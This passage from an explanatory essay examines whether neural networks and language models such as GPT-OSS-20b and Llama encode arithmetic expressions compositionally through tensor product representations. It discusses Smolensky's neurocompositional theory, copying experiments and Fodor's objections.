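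The method can fail, which makes its successes informative. McCoy and colleagues first tried it on small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. When all letters shared one role, so the formula did not encode order, the networks did very poorly.

The researchers then gave six kinds of task to GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI. The arithmetic problems had the form `a*b+c` or `a+b*c`, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. Of the 13,718 possible problems, they used 10,718 to fit the formula and 2,000 to test it. They replaced the vectors for the whole expression in all 25 sets of vectors the model produces, one per layer.

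The most successful formula assumed that each position holds its own symbol and all earlier ones. The roles recorded facts such as "second number, negative, after a plus sign". With these replacements, the model's accuracy on arithmetic fell by an average of 2.36 percentage points, a small loss but the largest among the six tasks.

The formula also allowed precise edits. To turn the 3 in `-2+3*-4` into an 8, the researchers subtracted the product for "3 in this role" wherever the formula placed it and added the product for "8 in this role". The model's answer should then change from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, as did edits that swapped two numbers. The average success rate was 90.3% across 31 types of edit in all six tasks, with 100 edits of each type. These results show that GPT-OSS uses the structure the formula describes.

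DISCOVER tests how a network encodes its input, not whether it stores intermediate results at the operators. The fillers in the arithmetic formula are digits, minus signs and operators, and none of them is the value of a sub-expression. GPT-OSS reads from left to right, so it has not reached b when it computes the vector at the "*" in `a*b+c`, and that vector cannot contain the product. The encoders in the 2021 study read in both directions, so they do not have this restriction.

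The result suggests that GPT-OSS can multiply as it begins to write its answer. Each term in the formula depends on one symbol and its role, so no term depends on both of the numbers being multiplied. Unless the terms work like logarithms, the inserted vectors don't contain the product. The model still answered almost as well as before, so it must be able to multiply after the vectors are inserted. It may normally compute the product earlier as well, but it doesn't need to.

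McCoy and colleagues describe two further limits. First, a successful formula may contain more information than the network does, because the network can ignore the excess. Second, the formula for arithmetic failed their test with new combinations. They left out certain pairings of filler and role while fitting each formula, then checked whether it could predict them from the other pairings. The formulas for the other five tasks did so clearly better than chance. For arithmetic, GPT-OSS might therefore have a separate code for each digit in each role, instead of one code per digit that it combines with a role. Noise could also explain the failure.

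### Causal studies of arithmetic in language models

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested directly whether a language model stores a partial sum. They gave Meta's 32-layer Llama-3-8B problems of the form A+B+C with numbers up to 100. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over many other problems that had the same symbol there. This kept the general form of the problem but erased information about the other numbers, so no position could hold A+B. In the next two layers, only the last position could collect information from the others, and after that it had to finish the calculation alone.

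This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model could solve. Mamidanna and colleagues took this as evidence that Llama does not compute A+B early, store it at B and add C later. Their experiment shows only that Llama does not need to do so. The last position might still add A and B before adding C. Three-number addition is also an easy case because the order of the additions makes no difference. The three-number problems included subtraction but no multiplication or division. When the researchers put two-number sums into short stories about cookies, the stripped-down model solved only 0.5% of those that the full model could solve.

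Intermediate results appear in a related model when the order of operations matters. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* reports a test of Llama 3.2-3B on expressions such as `2+3*3`, which translated the vectors at each layer into the words or numbers they correspond to most strongly. The intermediate result ranked first at some layer in 63.6% of the problems that the model solved. In several examples, swapping selected components between the "+" and "*" vectors made the model favour the answer it would get by doing the operations in the wrong order. This is causal evidence that the vectors encode which operation comes first, but not that the model uses the intermediate result, which the swap did not target.

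In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models carry out a single operation on two numbers. In Llama-3-8B, they found a set of components that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the middle and later layers, the set needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One of them is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range slightly more likely. For `226-68`, several such neurons together make 158 more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general method or a table of memorised answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that, in the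 earlier experiments, disabling these neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unharmed.

These findings are compatible with part-by-part processing, because they concern one operation at a time. A network could work out `x1+x2` with a set of rough rules, pass the result to the "/" and use another set to divide. It would follow the structure of the expression without having a general method for any step. Such a network could also fail on larger numbers, because its rules cover only the range it trained on. This would explain the failures on extrapolation problems even if the network combines the parts correctly.

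## What the finding means for Smolensky's theory of neural and symbolic computing

A network that follows the structure of an expression but carries out each step by rough rules is neither a symbol system nor a simple pattern matcher. Smolensky has long argued that human intelligence depends on a kind of computing that combines features of both. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, give it that name and argue that it also explains much of the recent progress in AI. Their argument has four steps:

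- Human cognition is both compositional and continuous.
- The AI systems of the 20th century were one or the other, and this held them back.
- Transformers are both to a limited degree, which is part of the reason for their success.
- Networks with explicit TPRs are both to a greater degree, and so they generalise better.

The 2021 finding fits the claim about transformers. It does not support the claim about explicit TPRs, because the intermediate results were no clearer in the TP-Transformer than in the plain transformer.

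### Compositional and continuous

According to what Smolensky and colleagues call the Compositionality Principle, the mind encodes complex information in structures built from simpler ones, and it processes the whole by combining the results for the parts. For example, "unlockable" can mean "impossible to lock" (un-lockable) or "possible to unlock" (unlock-able), depending on how its three pieces are grouped.

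Under the Continuity Principle, encoding and processing use real numbers, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "lock" and "fasten", get similar vectors, so a network that has learned something about one can apply it to the other. Continuity also makes learning possible, since training improves a network by adjusting its connections in many small steps.

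Smolensky and colleagues reject the idea of joining a symbol system to a neural network and giving each the tasks that suit it, because they think a single encoding often has to satisfy both principles. Their example is the French phrase "petit ami" (literally "small friend"). Speakers pronounce a t between the two words, although the t is silent when "petit" stands alone. They analyze this t as belonging partly to the end of the first word and partly to the beginning of the second. A TPR can represent that directly, whereas a string of discrete symbols has to put the t in one place or the other. If the role for the end of "petit" is (1, 0) and the role for the start of "ami" is (0, 1), the t can fill the blended role (0.5, 0.5), which puts half of it in each place.

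The example depends on a linguistic analysis that comes largely from Smolensky and his co-workers. It also has no counterpart in arithmetic, where a digit is either in the numerator or not. A pocket calculator evaluates expressions correctly using only discrete symbols. So although arithmetic can't show that intelligence needs continuity, it can be used to test whether a continuous system becomes compositional through training.

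### Why transformers did better than earlier systems

Symbolic AI programs could easily combine "lock" and "-able" into "lockable", but not relate "lock" to "fasten", because they stored those two words as unrelated symbols. Neural networks of the same period had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that each approach failed because it violated one of the two principles. But the early networks also had far less data and computing power than today's, so we can't tell from their failures how much the missing structure mattered.

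Smolensky and colleagues accept that more data and computing power contributed to recent progress in AI, but in a longer tutorial on the same theory, *Neurocompositional computing in human and machine intelligence* (2022), they argue that a qualitative change in how networks use that power also contributed. Convolutional networks, which process images, combine the analyses of small patches into analyses of larger ones. In a transformer, the attention weights form a graph whose links carry information between symbols. These links change with each input, and in language models they partly match the relations between words that linguists have proposed. Smolensky and colleagues call both kinds of network "first-generation" neurocompositional systems.

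They consider the transformer's structure limited because the graph disappears after each layer. For example, the attention weights at the "/" in `3/7` are links in the graph, but the head passes on only the average it computes with them. The next layer therefore receives no direct record of which symbol supplied what.

The TP-Transformer, which Smolensky and colleagues call second-generation, multiplies the average by a role vector before passing it on. The role vector acts as a label for the relation between the symbols, such as "denominator", and later layers can use that label.

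Even if the weights are lost, a plain transformer can preserve some of their information in other ways, and the 2021 results suggest that it did. A quotient depends on which number divides which, and the plain transformer's vectors at the "/" varied with quotients that the network still had to add to something else. If those vectors encode the quotients, enough of the structure survived from one layer to the next to compute them.

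### The digit-copying test

The most controlled evidence that explicit TPRs help comes from a simple copying task. A network reads five digits, such as 3, 9, 7, 4, 7, encodes the whole sequence and then reproduces it. Smolensky and colleagues removed from the training data every sequence in which any digit matched its position, such as a 1 in position 1 or a 2 in position 2. The example above was excluded because it has a 4 in position 4. To copy it, a network must combine what it has learned about the digit 4 in other positions with what it has learned about position 4 from other digits.

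They trained 100 networks of each of three designs. The oldest design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and has little built-in compositional structure. A network passed only if it copied every possible five-digit sequence correctly.

| Network | Networks that learned the task perfectly | Effect of more digits in unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
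| LSTM | None of 100 | Accuracy fell progressively |
| Transformer | About a third | Little change |
| TP-Transformer | Over two thirds | Little change |

Given 3, 9, 7, 4, 7, the LSTM tended to answer 3, 9, 4, 7, 7, moving the 4 to a position where that digit had appeared in training. All three designs eventually reached 100% accuracy on sequences like those in training, but the TP-Transformer needed about a tenth as many training examples.

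With 100 networks of each kind, the gap between a third and two thirds is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the pass mark may exaggerate it. If the sequences use all ten digits, there are 100,000 of them, and a network that copies 99,999 correctly still fails. Smolensky and colleagues write that the plain transformer had no difficulty with the unfamiliar combinations. It was less reliable and needed more data.

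Copying is also a nearly ideal task for a TPR, because the answer consists only of fillers and their positions. A network can copy `4*5` without calculating 20. The test therefore shows that explicit roles help a network track each digit's position, but not that they help it calculate the value of part of an expression.

Smolensky and colleagues also review TPR networks for harder tasks. One answers questions about short stories. Its lead over the previous best system grew as the researchers restricted certain characters' names to fewer kinds of question in training. Another turns problems stated in English into computer programs, and has produced programs of up to 55 commands without an error. These results are impressive for their time, but the networks also differed from their competitors in ways other than using TPRs. For instance, the second network produces whole commands, while earlier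 models produced one symbol at a time.

### Where the 2021 finding fits

Smolensky and colleagues do not cite the 2021 study in their article, although Smolensky, Fernandez and Gao worked on both and the article discusses how the TP-Transformer handles maths problems. Microsoft Research's project page, *Neurocompositional AI* (2022), lists the 2021 study among the project's publications. The project aims to embed symbolic computing in neural networks using TPRs. Russin and colleagues did not present their experiment as a test of the theory, so reading it as one is an interpretation.

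Their method tests for both of the theory's principles at once. A vector at the "+" that varies with the sum is a sign of compositionality, and the requirement that similar sums have similar vectors is a form of continuity. A network could compute every intermediate result correctly and still score about zero if it gave nearby numbers such as 20 and 21 codes as unrelated as the symbols for "lock" and "fasten". The positive correlations therefore fit the theory better than they fit the idea that the network contains a purely symbolic machine.

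The finding fits the claim about transformers in particular, since the pattern appeared in a network with no special structure beyond ordinary attention. But this is weak confirmation, because Smolensky and colleagues call the compositionality of transformers limited without saying how limited, and almost any modest correlation would fit that description. They also claim that this compositional structure is a reason for the transformer's success, but in the 2021 study accuracy did not rise and fall with the correlations.

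One of the TPR networks in their article offers better evidence of such a connection. It answered questions about Wikipedia articles, and it sometimes encoded the name "Who", as in the television character Dr. Who, as if it were a question word. When it did, it was five times more likely to answer incorrectly. The 2021 study did not look for this kind of link between errors in encoding a part and errors in the output.

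The 2021 study does not support the claim that explicit TPRs work better. The overall correlations at the operators were almost the same in both networks, even though the TP-Transformer was slightly larger and had trained for much longer. Perhaps the role vectors improved something that distances between vectors cannot measure. But Schlag and colleagues' test scores show no clear benefit on the extrapolation problems either.

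The TP-Transformer may have done better at copying than at these problems because arithmetic expressions are nested. In `(x1+x2)/x3`, a whole sum fills the role of numerator. The mathematics of TPRs allows one structure to fill a role in another, but Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that second-generation networks lack the operations for this, which they expect a third generation to have. Copying a row of five digits needs no nesting, so the copying test would not expose this limitation. Smolensky and colleagues also note that nothing in the current design pushes a network to use the separation between fillers and roles.

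### Do the parts of a TPR have any effect?

Fodor rejected TPRs as an answer to his 1988 argument. He and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a TPR do no causal work, because they are not actually present in the network. The earlier example of `3/7` can illustrate this with different role vectors. Let 3 be (1, 2) and 7 be (2, 1) as before, but let the numerator role be (1, 1) and the denominator role (1, −1):

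```
        numerator    denominator    sum
3/7       1  1          2 -2        3 -1
          2  2          1 -1        3  1
```

The network contains only the sum, as four neurons with the activities 3, −1, 3 and 1, and neither digit's vector appears among them. When a machine reads "A&B" from a tape, the "A" is physically there and can trigger a rule. In the network, only the four activities can affect anything. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that parts that exist only in a mathematical analysis cannot explain why the network behaves systematically.

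Smolensky agreed in his reply that the individual activities and connections cause the behaviour, but argued that the parts are still needed to explain it. In the example, averaging the two columns gives (1, 2), the vector for 3. Connections that compute this average will recover the numerator of every fraction encoded in the same way. A list of activities would describe each case separately, but it would not explain why the same connections work for all of them.

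Fodor could reply that if the parts of a TPR behave exactly like symbols, the network merely implements a symbol system, which he and Pylyshyn had always allowed. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* recounts how arguments of this kind encouraged a long-standing tendency to dismiss networks as models of only simple perception. Smolensky's best answer is that a TPR can encode the blended role of the t in "petit ami", while an ordinary symbol structure cannot.

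Later experiments addressed the causal question more concretely. Smolensky and colleagues describe a network that converts simple English commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. An analysis had shown that a TPR closely matched the network's internal encoding. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "twice" in its role and added the one for "thrice", the network produced three jumps. In an eight-word command, they replaced five words this way, one after another. The original output had 13 actions, and the altered encoding produced the correct 30 for the new command.

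Each replacement changes the activity of every neuron, so Fodor could still argue that the neurons are the real causes. But many philosophers count one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second. By that standard, the encoded word "twice" is a cause of the two jumps. Fodor's objection is stronger against the 2021 finding than against this experiment, because nobody has edited a sum in those two networks to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

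### Learning to be compositional

Russin's later work puts less emphasis on network design. In their 2024 review, Russin and colleagues describe two ways to make a network behave compositionally. One is to build a suitable bias into the architecture, as the TP-Transformer does. The other is metalearning, in which a network trains on many different tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. They suggest that the training of large language models works partly this way.

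Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, tested the idea with a task that psychologists had given to people. Each coloured animal belongs at a point on a grid, where the colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other. Anyone who has worked out "blue" and "alligator" separately can therefore place a blue alligator. The learner studies nine of the 25 pairs of five colours and five animals, then has to place the other 16.

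An untrained network that learned only by adjusting its connections mastered the nine pairs when they came in random order, but did poorly on new pairs. The researchers then trained a network on many similar tasks. Afterwards, with its connections frozen, it could read the nine examples in its input and place new pairs correctly. Like people, it also did better when related examples were grouped. In the original experiment, 47 of 58 people generalised with grouped examples, compared with 36 of 60 with shuffled ones. Existing large language models showed both patterns too.

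The first network's failure may be compatible with the 2021 finding, even though the two maths networks also learned only by adjusting their connections. The maths networks had two million training questions for each kind of problem, while the first network had nine examples. The grid task also requires correct answers for unfamiliar combinations, whereas the 2021 study looked for intermediate results inside the networks as they processed short expressions of forms they had met in training. A network could encode such results for familiar problems and still fail on unfamiliar ones, as both maths networks often did.

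Metalearning weakens the case for special architectures, because it produced compositional behaviour without explicit tensor product representations (TPRs). However, the researchers still supplied the structure through the training tasks, which they chose to follow simple rules. Success on the grid also does not show how the network encodes colours and animals, and it might have learned something close to a TPR.

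### Scale or designed structure

Russin and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by leaving open whether larger networks and more data would be enough to reach human-level compositionality, or whether it would take systems "explicitly designed to facilitate compositional processing". They added that strict compositionality is not always an advantage, since people who learn a language also have to learn its exceptions.

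Smolensky has continued to work on designed structure. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a modified transformer without training it. They wrote programs as lists of simple rules, each storing a value when certain conditions hold, and translated these programs into the network's connections. The network can follow a pattern from one example. If the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", then the correct continuation for "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)".

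The researchers also used patterns of random, meaningless symbols to make sure that success did not depend on knowledge of English. They designed every connection, so they know exactly how the network works, and they proved that their programming language can express any computation. This establishes that a kind of transformer can process symbols systematically. Smolensky and colleagues leave it to others to test the hypothesis that trained language models use the same mechanism.

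AI models solved several long-open problems in mathematics in 2026, which makes it much harder to argue that trained networks cannot reason about complex structures. But this does not show how the models solved the problems, or whether they store intermediate results in the way the 2021 study proposed.

Scale and structure may be compatible. McCoy and colleagues found that TPRs closely approximate the internal encodings of seven language models, although no one had designed those models to use them. Training may therefore produce much of the structure that Smolensky set out to build in. If so, building it in might mainly help a network learn faster. This would fit the copying test, where all three designs eventually mastered the familiar sequences but the TP-Transformer needed far fewer examples.
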